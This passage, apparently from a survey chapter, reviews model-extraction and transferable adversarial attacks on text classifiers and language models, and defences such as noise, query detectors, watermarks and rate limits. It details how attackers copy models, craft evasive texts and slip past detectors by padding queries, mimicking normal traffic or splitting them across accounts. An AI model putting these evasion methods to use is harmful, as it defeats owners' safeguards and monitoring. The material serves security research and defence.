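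Papernot and colleagues suggest why an inaccurate copy can still be useful for an attack. Their attack requires only whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the model's error, and the copy and the target agreed on this far more often than chance. On traffic signs, examples from a copy with 60.1% accuracy transferred to the target about as well as, or better than, those from copies with 71.4% accuracy. For text, the copy similarly has to identify which words affect the label and which substitutes move the label toward the one the attacker wants.

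Transfer fails when the target doesn't share the copy's weaknesses. When Papernot and colleagues trained a target network for recognizing digits on altered images, new images altered by the same amount fooled the copy 93.6% of the time but the target only 1.3% of the time. Differences in training data can matter too. In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) trained their local model on a different dataset from the target's. With one attempt per text, their success rate ranged from 0.7% on a spam dataset to 54.6% on a dataset of sensitive information.

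### Transfer from copies of BERT

In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested both stages on text classifiers. Their targets were BERT models fine-tuned on American customer reviews from Trustpilot, Yelp reviews, AG News, and blog posts on ten topics. The simulated attacker also started from BERT and saw the target's probabilities. For each dataset, the attacker sent as many queries as the target had training texts. The queries were the training texts without their labels, Amazon reviews, or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

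| Dataset | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy: target's own texts | Copy: Amazon reviews | Copy: news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 22,142 | 85.5% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| Yelp | 520,000 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 94.1% | 91.1% |
| AG News | 112,000 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Blog posts | 7,098 | 97.1% | 96.8% | 88.2% | 83.1% |

When trained on Amazon reviews, the copies of the two sentiment models came within 1.5 percentage points of the targets' accuracy. With a tenth of the queries, the Trustpilot copy still reached 80.0% accuracy, but the blog classifier's copy, trained on about 700 Amazon reviews, fell to 36.8%.

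In the second stage, the researchers used the copy's gradients to find the most influential word pieces and then misspelled them. The program could insert, delete or swap letters, imitate a wrong keystroke, substitute a similar-sounding letter, or copy a common typing error recorded on Wikipedia. The table compares this attack with three that use only a model's scores. It shows how many of the adversarial examples made on the copy also fooled the target. The copies were trained on news articles for AG News and on Amazon reviews in the other cases.

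| Attack | Type of edit | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG News | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient-guided typos | misspellings | 48.6% | 35.5% | 47.5% | 64.9% |
| TextFooler | near-synonyms | 27.5% | 17.3% | 18.5% | 34.7% |
| DeepWordBug | misspellings | 18.4% | 18.5% | 25.6% | 52.9% |
| TextBugger | mainly misspellings | 21.3% | 16.3% | 16.1% | 41.2% |

On Trustpilot, 48.6% of the gradient-guided examples fooled the target, compared with 27.5% for TextFooler, which He and colleagues treat as a black-box baseline. This comparison is weak evidence of how much having a copy helps. TextFooler's results change with the number of queries used to train the copy, so the researchers seem to have run it on the copy too. The gradient-guided attack also has looser constraints, since it can introduce typos, while TextFooler has to find near-synonyms that pass its filters.

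Typos alone don't explain the gap, because DeepWordBug also misspells words and did worse than TextFooler on Trustpilot. The gradients may have helped, but so may heavier editing, which generally makes transfer easier. He and colleagues don't report how many words each attack changed. Some of the Trustpilot successes may be reviews that the target would have mislabelled anyway, since it gets 14.5% of unaltered reviews wrong.

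Attacks succeed much less often when the attacker works only on a copy. On AG News, TextFooler succeeded on about 87% of texts when Guo and colleagues ran it directly against BERT, but only 18.5% of the examples it made on He and colleagues' copy also fooled the original model. The two figures come from different BERT models and count success differently, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain all of it. Sending five times as many extraction queries raised the transfer rate of the gradient-guided typos from 47.5% to 53.6% on AG News and from 35.5% to 43.3% on Yelp, but made almost no difference on Trustpilot.

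### Copies with a different architecture

An attacker may not know which pretrained network the target's owner used. He et al. tested this case by using the smaller version of BERT to copy six AG News classifiers.

| Target network | Copy's accuracy | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT, larger | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 89.5% | 36.4% |
| XLNet, smaller | 89.3% | 34.4% |
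| XLNet, larger | 89.7% | 32.7% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 89.7% | 27.7% |

The copies were about equally accurate, so the attacker could not have told from accuracy that transfer to the larger RoBERTa was much worse. A larger copy doesn't necessarily produce examples that transfer better. When the target was the smaller BERT, a copy based on the larger BERT was slightly more accurate than one based on the smaller BERT (90.7% against 90.5%), but only 37.2% of its adversarial examples transferred. When the target and copy were both based on the larger BERT, 59.3% transferred. In Krishna and colleagues' extraction experiments, a stronger pretrained model gave a more accurate copy whether or not it matched the target, but for evasion, matching the target seems to matter more.

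### Trying many texts from one search

GBDA makes transfer easier because the attacker can draw as many different texts as needed from the probabilities produced by a single search. Guo and colleagues ran the search on GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same public datasets as the targets, so the attack needed no extraction queries. They sent up to 1,000 of these texts to a target, one at a time, until the target mislabeled one.

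Using only the labels BERT returned, this attack reduced its accuracy from 97.3% to 2.6% on Yelp, with 43 queries per text, and from 93.0% to 8.5% on IMDB, with 116. On IMDB, the same GPT-2 searches also reduced accuracy to 12.1% for XLNet, 13.1% for ALBERT and 17.4% for RoBERTa, with 149 to 205 queries per review.

These results look much better than He and colleagues' transfer rates partly because the attacker gets many attempts. If each text had an independent 5% chance of fooling the target, 100 texts would include at least one success 99.4% of the time. Texts from the same search resemble each other, so the real benefit is smaller, but a low transfer rate for single texts can still produce a high overall success rate. However, the attacker has to send the target many failed variants, which the original two-stage attack avoids.

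### Recent attacks with local stand-ins

*SEP-Attack*, from 2026, needs far fewer attempts. It replaces the copy with several local models trained without the target's answers. To attack BERT, it uses ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network. It searches for synonym substitutions that make these models less confident in the correct label, varying the weight given to each model between searches. Each search first changes up to about 20% of the words, then undoes the least useful changes until no more than 15% of the words are changed.

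The attacker sends the target the ten most promising texts, which are those that still mislead the stand-ins after another small change. The attacker assumes that such texts don't depend on the quirks of one model. The attack succeeded against BERT on 70.2% of MR snippets, 58.8% of AG News items, 93.0% of Yelp reviews and 99.1% of IMDB reviews. An older method that runs TextFooler on a group of stand-ins succeeded on 19.1%, 12.7%, 27.5% and 37.4%, respectively.

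On AG News, removing either the special weighting or the final selection lowered success by at most 1.5 percentage points, so most of the improvement probably comes from searching repeatedly and being able to undo earlier changes. Longer texts also help the attack, since a 15% cap allows about 32 changes in an average IMDB review. The study did not have people check the labels, so some of these successes may be texts whose sentiment really changed.

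The attack also worked on commercial sentiment services, succeeding on 75.3% of Yelp reviews against Google's and 64.1% against Alibaba's. It succeeded on 64.4% of Yelp reviews against GPT-3.5 and 72.9% against Mistral 7B, two older language models prompted to classify the reviews. Adversarial training of BERT reduced the attack's success rate on AG News from 58.8% to 33.3%.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, build their local model by querying the target with only 50 texts. They sort the texts and the target's labels into three clusters of similar meaning and train a small network to predict the cluster. They then replace words with synonyms, favouring changes that push the text towards the most distant cluster.

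Trying one altered text per original changed the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for 45.5% of tweets labelled by emotion and 41.4% of film-review sentences. Trying five succeeded on about 69% of both. The film-review task has five labels from "very negative" to "very positive", so a shift from "negative" to "very negative" counts as a success. The rates therefore aren't comparable with those for two-label sentiment models. A network trained on 50 answers can't have learned many of GPT-4o's particular mistakes, so many of the successful edits probably affect a range of models, or change the text enough to justify a neighbouring label.

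Some label-only attacks use a local model to choose which words to change, then query the target for the rest of the search. *OASIS* includes two such attacks. VIWHard trains a program on a local model to recognise vulnerable words, and LimeAttack uses a simple local approximation to estimate each word's importance. Against zero-shot Qwen2.5 on SST-2, they succeeded on 45.4% and 47.2% of texts, while the best of the other single attacks reached 34.6%. Against the fine-tuned version, however, they succeeded on 17.7% and 22.9%, compared with 37.5% for the best single attack.

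### When a copy pays for itself

Extraction has a large cost at the start, while a direct attack pays for its search again on every text. Let E be the number of extraction queries, d the queries a direct attack uses per evaded text, and s the queries per evaded text when the attacker has a copy. The copy saves queries once the number of evaded texts exceeds

E/(d − s).

The table applies this calculation to He and colleagues' extraction budgets and transfer rates, and uses Guo and colleagues' TextFooler figures for the direct attack. TextFooler used 357 queries per AG News text and 743 per Yelp review. Dividing these by its success rates of 87% and 93% gives the number of queries per success. With a copy, an attacker whose texts transfer 47.5% of the time has to send about 2.1 finished texts for each success.

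| | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction queries | 112,000 | 520,000 |
| Direct attack, queries per evaded text | 411 | 797 |
| With a copy, queries per evaded text | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Evaded texts needed to break even | 274 | 655 |

These figures are rough because the copy-based attack uses typos and TextFooler uses synonyms. They also depend on the direct attack used for comparison: BERT-Attack needs only 213 queries per AG News text, which raises the break-even point from 274 evaded texts to 472. If a tenth of the extraction queries produced a copy with the same transfer rate, the break-even points against TextFooler would fall to 28 for AG News and 66 for Yelp, but He and colleagues measured only the accuracy of such copies, not their transfer. Using five times the original number of extraction queries would raise the AG News figure to about 1,370, because the slightly better transfer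 rate saves almost no queries per text.

Where public labelled data exist, an attacker can train a stand-in on them without spending queries on extracting a copy. *SEP-Attack* uses stand-ins and sends at most ten queries per text, so it saves queries from the first text onward. He and colleagues did not compare their copies with models trained independently on labelled texts, so their results don't show how much better a copy would have to be to justify the queries used to extract it.

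The calculation also treats all evaded texts as equally useful. This is reasonable for a spammer with thousands of messages, who can ignore the half that fail. But a 48.6% transfer rate is little help to someone who needs a positive label for one particular review if that review is among the failures. A few hundred direct queries would also cost them far less than making a copy.

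## Limiting what the query interface reveals

Extraction and most evasion attacks depend on answers from the target model, whose owner decides what the answers contain and who can get them. The owner can make the answers less informative, watch for suspicious queries, mark the answers so that a copy of the model is recognisable, or limit how many texts each customer may send. All of these can inconvenience honest users. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) proposes, as a minimum standard, that a defence should lower the copy's accuracy by more than it lowers the target's, since otherwise the owner might as well deploy a worse model.

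### Labels and coarser scores

The simplest measure is to return the label without the probabilities. Users who only need labels lose nothing, but a company can no longer use the probabilities to sort reviews or to pick out uncertain ones for staff to check.

Hiding the probabilities does little to stop copying. He and colleagues found that copies made without them were only slightly less accurate on four datasets, as Krishna and colleagues found with their SST-2 model. The copies were, however, less useful for evasion. The table shows the copies' accuracy and how often adversarial examples made on them transferred to the target.

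| Dataset | Copy's accuracy: probabilities | Copy's accuracy: labels only | Transfer: probabilities | Transfer: labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 85.3% | 84.6% | 48.6% | 40.2% |
| Yelp | 94.1% | 93.7% | 35.5% | 21.6% |
| AG News | 90.5% | 90.0% | 47.5% | 33.0% |
| Blog posts | 88.2% | 85.6% | 64.9% | 51.4% |

In *PRADA* (2018), Mika Juuti and colleagues report the same pattern for images. Giving the attacker probabilities instead of only labels improved a copy's agreement with its target by at most three percentage points, but raised transfer on handwritten digits from 48% to 65%. One likely reason is that an evader needs to know how strongly each part of an input affects the score, and labels reveal this only near the decision boundary.

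Rounding the probabilities hinders an attacker who solves for a linear model's exact weights but makes little difference to one who trains a network to copy the classifier. In *ES Attack* (2020), rounding lowered the accuracy of copied image classifiers by less than one percentage point on three datasets and raised it on a fourth.

An owner can also soften the probabilities by dividing the model's scores by a constant before the softmax function, which leaves the label unchanged. He and colleagues tried a constant of 5, but transfer rose on all four datasets, for example from 48.6% to 58.7% on Trustpilot. Softening probably helped the copy, as it does when attackers apply it themselves.

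### Noise

He and colleagues also added random noise with a mean of zero to each probability. If a two-label model is almost certain, with probabilities close to 1 and 0, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each reverses their order about 8% of the time. The heaviest noise in the study lowered the target's accuracy on Yelp by 7.8 percentage points, close to this estimate. Accuracy fell further on AG News and the blog posts, which have four and ten labels, because more wrong labels could receive a higher probability than the right one.

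| Dataset | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 85.5% → 63.2% | 85.3% → 82.7% | 48.6% → 28.3% |
| Yelp | 95.6% → 87.8% | 94.1% → 92.5% | 35.5% → 16.6% |
| AG News | 94.5% → 76.4% | 90.5% → 89.0% | 47.5% → 20.0% |
| Blog posts | 97.1% → 62.2% | 88.2% → 81.8% | 64.9% → 32.8% |

This defence falls far short of Ullah and Khojasteh's standard. On Trustpilot, the target lost 22.3 percentage points of accuracy and the copy lost 2.6, which left the copy almost 20 points more accurate than the target. The trade-off was best on Yelp, but even there the copy lost only a fifth of a point for each point the target lost.

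The copy can be more accurate than the noisy target because training averages over many answers. The training loss is lowest when the copy's probability for a group of similar texts equals the average of the target's answers for them. Suppose the noise gives honest customers the wrong label for 30% of a group of similar negative reviews. A majority vote over 25 such reviews would be wrong less than 2% of the time. The attacker doesn't have to hold a vote or repeat any query, because fitting one model to all the answers has much the same effect.

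Transfer fell by about half, which looks more promising, but these rates seem to have been measured on the target without its noise. The noisy target mislabelled 36.8% of ordinary Trustpilot reviews, so it is unlikely to have mislabelled only 28.3% of the altered ones. Lighter noise lowered the target's accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points. It also reduced transfer on three of the four datasets, but by less than returning only labels did.

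Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, calculate how many queries an attacker needs to average out the noise in the answer to a single text. If every query gets fresh noise, averaging M answers divides the variance of the noise by M, and no other method does better in the worst case. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth therefore takes 100 queries. The owner can prevent this by computing the noise from the text, so that the same text always gets the same answer. The attacker then has to vary the text. In the toy sentiment model, adding a word with a weight of 0, such as "overall", leaves the true score unchanged but produces new noise. Wang and colleagues point out that their result puts no limit on extraction, because an attacker copying the classifier pools information from many different texts.

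They propose adding noise only for accounts that a detector has flagged, instead of banning them. Other customers still get exact answers, and a mistaken flag does less harm than a mistaken ban, so the owner can flag more accounts. For language models that answer in free text, Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, instead steer suspicious users towards true but useless facts, which lowered the copies' agreement by 6.2% on average. A classifier that returns only labels can't use this defence, because it can't add facts to its output.

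Ullah and Khojasteh's own method shifts the other probabilities in the direction that should most harm a copy in training. It stops before another label overtakes the top one, so the label never changes. Copies of three image classifiers lost 13 to 30 percentage points of accuracy, while the targets lost none. But an attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on the labels, an objection *D-ADD* (2025) raises against defences of this kind. On two of the datasets, copies trained on labels were 17.1 and 29.7 points more accurate than copies trained on the altered probabilities. The method therefore protects no better than hiding the probabilities, and it gives distorted figures to customers who rely on them. In a sentiment model with two labels, it also has only one independent probability to distort.

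### Recognising nonsensical queries

Krishna and colleagues tested a classifier that recognises nonsensical queries, so that the service can answer them at random. They trained it on the target model's scores and last-layer embeddings to separate real examples from queries built on Wikipedia text. It correctly classified 98.8% of queries to a question-answering model and 99.3% of queries to a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It did about as well on strings of random words, which it had not seen in training, but its accuracy was only 87.4% on real sentence pairs with their words shuffled.

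The classifier detected these queries partly because the researchers had assembled them from mismatched or random words. A sentiment model accepts any single sentence, so an attacker can send natural ones. Krishna and colleagues say that the classifier is useful only where real queries are hard to collect, which isn't true of film reviews. A classifier strict enough to reject ordinary Wikipedia sentences would also reject honest customers' texts that differ from the training data.

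A model can instead have a special label for inputs that make no sense. A question-answering model with a "no answer" option gave that answer to 97.2% of the random queries and 78.6% of the Wikipedia-based ones, and the resulting copies were much worse than the target. But the attacker can see which queries got this label and leave them out of the copy's training data.

### PRADA and the distances between queries

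Queries that look harmless one at a time may form a suspicious series. Juuti and colleagues' detector, PRADA, examines all the queries from one customer:

1. For each new query, calculate the distance to the nearest stored query that received the same label.
2. Once there are more than 100 distances, discard any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean.
3. Use the Shapiro–Wilk test to measure how closely the rest follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A value near 1 means a close fit.
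4. Raise an alarm if the value falls below a chosen threshold.

Distances between random points in a bounded space are close to normally distributed, and so were the distances between ordinary test images. Extraction attacks of the time made new images by changing old ones in steps of a fixed size, so many of the distances between their images were nearly equal. On handwritten digits, PRADA detected Papernot and colleagues' attack after 120 queries, only the last 20 of which were altered images, and raised no false alarms.

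Attackers can hide this pattern by adding dummy queries that fill out the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that disguising 1,600 attack queries would take at least 14,274 dummies. Other attacks may not need dummies. *ES Attack* reports that PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 artificial digit images it examined.

PRADA suits text less well because text attackers don't usually create queries by changing earlier ones in fixed steps. They send sentences from an existing collection, or strings of random words, so the distances between their queries need not cluster. Honest queries don't always follow a bell curve either. With images, series of photographs of the same road sign caused many false alarms, and a customer's reviews of one product could plausibly do the same. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied PRADA to text. PRADA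 flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms didn't help identify attackers.

### Comparing windows of traffic

Liu and colleagues' own detector, from June 2026, tests whether a batch of queries as a whole resembles normal traffic. It takes a window of 1,500 queries, from one account or many, and converts each query to an embedding. It then compares the window with an equally large sample of past normal queries:

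difference = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the normal sample − 2 × average similarity between the two.

The result is close to zero if both contain the same mixture of texts. The detector averages this result over 20 normal samples and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The owner sets the threshold by comparing pairs of normal samples and taking the level that 95% of these comparisons stay below. This requires no examples of attacks. With one normal sample per window, the detector raised false alarms on 5.3% of normal windows, close to the 5% expected from this threshold. Averaging over 20 samples reduced the rate to 0.3%.

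The researchers tested 14 combinations of attack queries and normal queries. They also mixed the two, as happens when an attacker adds normal queries or spreads the attack over many accounts. The table shows how often the detector caught the attack for different shares of attack queries in the window.

| Test | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
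| SST-2, Wikipedia-based queries | 52.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SST-2, random words | 88.0% | 100% | 100% |
| SST-2, MeaeQ | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| IMDB, MeaeQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An attacker who wants 6,735 answers and sends only 5% of the traffic has to spread the queries over 90 windows, and would almost certainly set off an alarm in at least one. But an alarm in mixed traffic doesn't show which customer caused it. An attacker who needs only a few hundred answers could stay well below 5%, a range that Liu and colleagues did not test. The detector also needs large windows. In a test on five of the combinations, with the attacker sending 10% of the traffic, reducing the window to 100 queries lowered the detection rate from 93.6% to 4.8%.

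An attacker who knows about the detector can choose queries that resemble normal traffic. When Liu and colleagues modified MeaeQ this way, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, but the copy's agreement with the target also fell, from 78.3% to 70.1%. A patient attacker might do better by getting queries into the sample of normal traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of that sample, the detector raised false alarms on 62.7% of normal windows.

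In the sentiment tests, the attackers sent only random words or text based on Wikipedia, which the detector had to tell apart from film reviews. Real reviews would be much harder to detect because they are what the service normally receives. They also made better queries than Wikipedia text in Dai and colleagues' IMDB experiments.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a deliberate oddity in the target's answers that a copy will reproduce. It helps the owner prove copying but doesn't prevent it. Krishna and colleagues gave wrong answers to a random 0.1% of queries and recorded them. To check a suspected copy, the owner sends it the same queries. On the sentence-pair task, a copy trained for three passes over the answers repeated 52.8% of the recorded mistakes, and one trained for ten passes repeated 87.2%. A copy of the unmarked model gave the same wrong answers only 2.8% of the time. The watermark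 lowered the copies' accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the attacker had little reason to suspect it.

The watermark gives honest customers one wrong answer in a thousand. It also often misses small attacks, since an attacker who sends 201 queries has an 82% chance of receiving no marked answer. The owner can check only copies that outsiders can query, so they can't check a copy that an attacker keeps private to prepare evasive texts. Krishna and colleagues also describe ways to remove the watermark, such as extracting a second copy from the first with different queries.

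*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers can remove several more elaborate watermarks too. To create these, the owner adds a pattern to ordinary inputs and trains the target to give them a wrong label. To remove them, the attacker makes large changes to some ordinary inputs, assigns them random labels and trains the model on them along with correctly labelled data. This disrupts the boundary between marked and unmarked inputs. With one image watermark, the share of marked inputs given the watermark's label fell from 99.9% to 3.8%, while the model's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

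To make their own watermark, Xiao and colleagues train the target to give the same label to inputs from several unrelated categories, without adding a pattern to the inputs. Further training keeps the network's internal representations of these inputs close together, so that they stay close in a copy. It also makes them similar enough to the representations of ordinary inputs for the copy to learn the shared label.

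Their one test on text used a model that sorts encyclopedia entries by topic. The watermark lowered its accuracy from 98.2% to 98.0%. Copies made with each of two extraction methods gave telltale labels to 97.3% and 94.3% of the marked texts, respectively. After the removal attack, the figures were still 88.7% and 80.6%, compared with 15.4% for an unmarked model. Across all their tests, the lowest figure after removal was 64.7%, for an image classifier.

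The removal attack exploits a weakness of the older watermarks that the new one avoids by design, so an attack aimed at the new watermark might remove more of it. The check would also have to change for sentiment models. It counts marked texts that get either the chosen label or a second label that removal tends to push them towards, so a model with only two labels would always score 100%.

### Effects on evasion by repeated queries

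Hiding the probabilities hinders a direct evasion attack more than it hinders extraction, because the attacker is left with label-only methods, which tend to need more queries or change more words. Rounding the probabilities also hinders direct evasion, but less. If the model labels a text confidently, the rounded probability may not change until the attacker has made several edits.

Adding fresh noise to every query can help the evader, who can submit the same text until the label changes by chance. In the toy model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the score would make "a dull film with one funny scene" positive 24% of the time. At least one of five submissions of the unaltered review would succeed about three quarters of the time. If the owner computes the noise from the text, so that identical submissions get the same label, the evader can try harmless variations instead.

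Watermarks don't hinder evasion, but monitoring could work better against it than against extraction. A direct attack often sends dozens or hundreds of versions of one text, which are far more alike than ordinary queries. Honest users also resubmit edited drafts, but seldom that many. Juuti and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested their detectors only on extraction, so how well these detectors would catch evasion is unknown. An attacker who prepares texts on a local model and sends only the finished versions would leave little to detect.

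### Rate limits, prices and contract terms

A rate limit caps how many texts an account may send in a given time. With a limit of 100 a day, TextFooler's average of 166 queries per film-review snippet would take two days, and its 1,134 queries per IMDB review would take twelve. A small MeaeQ attack of 201 queries would take three days, and Krishna and colleagues' 67,349 queries would take almost two years. The same limit would make the service useless to a company with thousands of reviews to classify.

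Rate limits also depend on accounts being hard to get. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that people trying to reproduce Claude's abilities used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. They averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed. Dai and Dong found that splitting queries across sessions also delayed detection by their system.

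Higher prices have a similar drawback. Xuanli He and colleagues estimated that the queries needed to copy their Trustpilot model would cost $22 at Google's prices and $66 at IBM's. Even a tenfold increase would hardly deter a competitor, but it would be a serious cost to customers who use the service every day.

Contract terms can forbid customers to train competing models on the service's answers or to probe it for errors. These terms don't technically prevent an attack, but they can give the owner grounds to close accounts or sue, and a watermark can provide evidence that a product is a copy. This threat deters an established company more than a spammer who uses a false name. Ullah and Khojasteh describe the 24,000 accounts in the Claude case as fraudulent.
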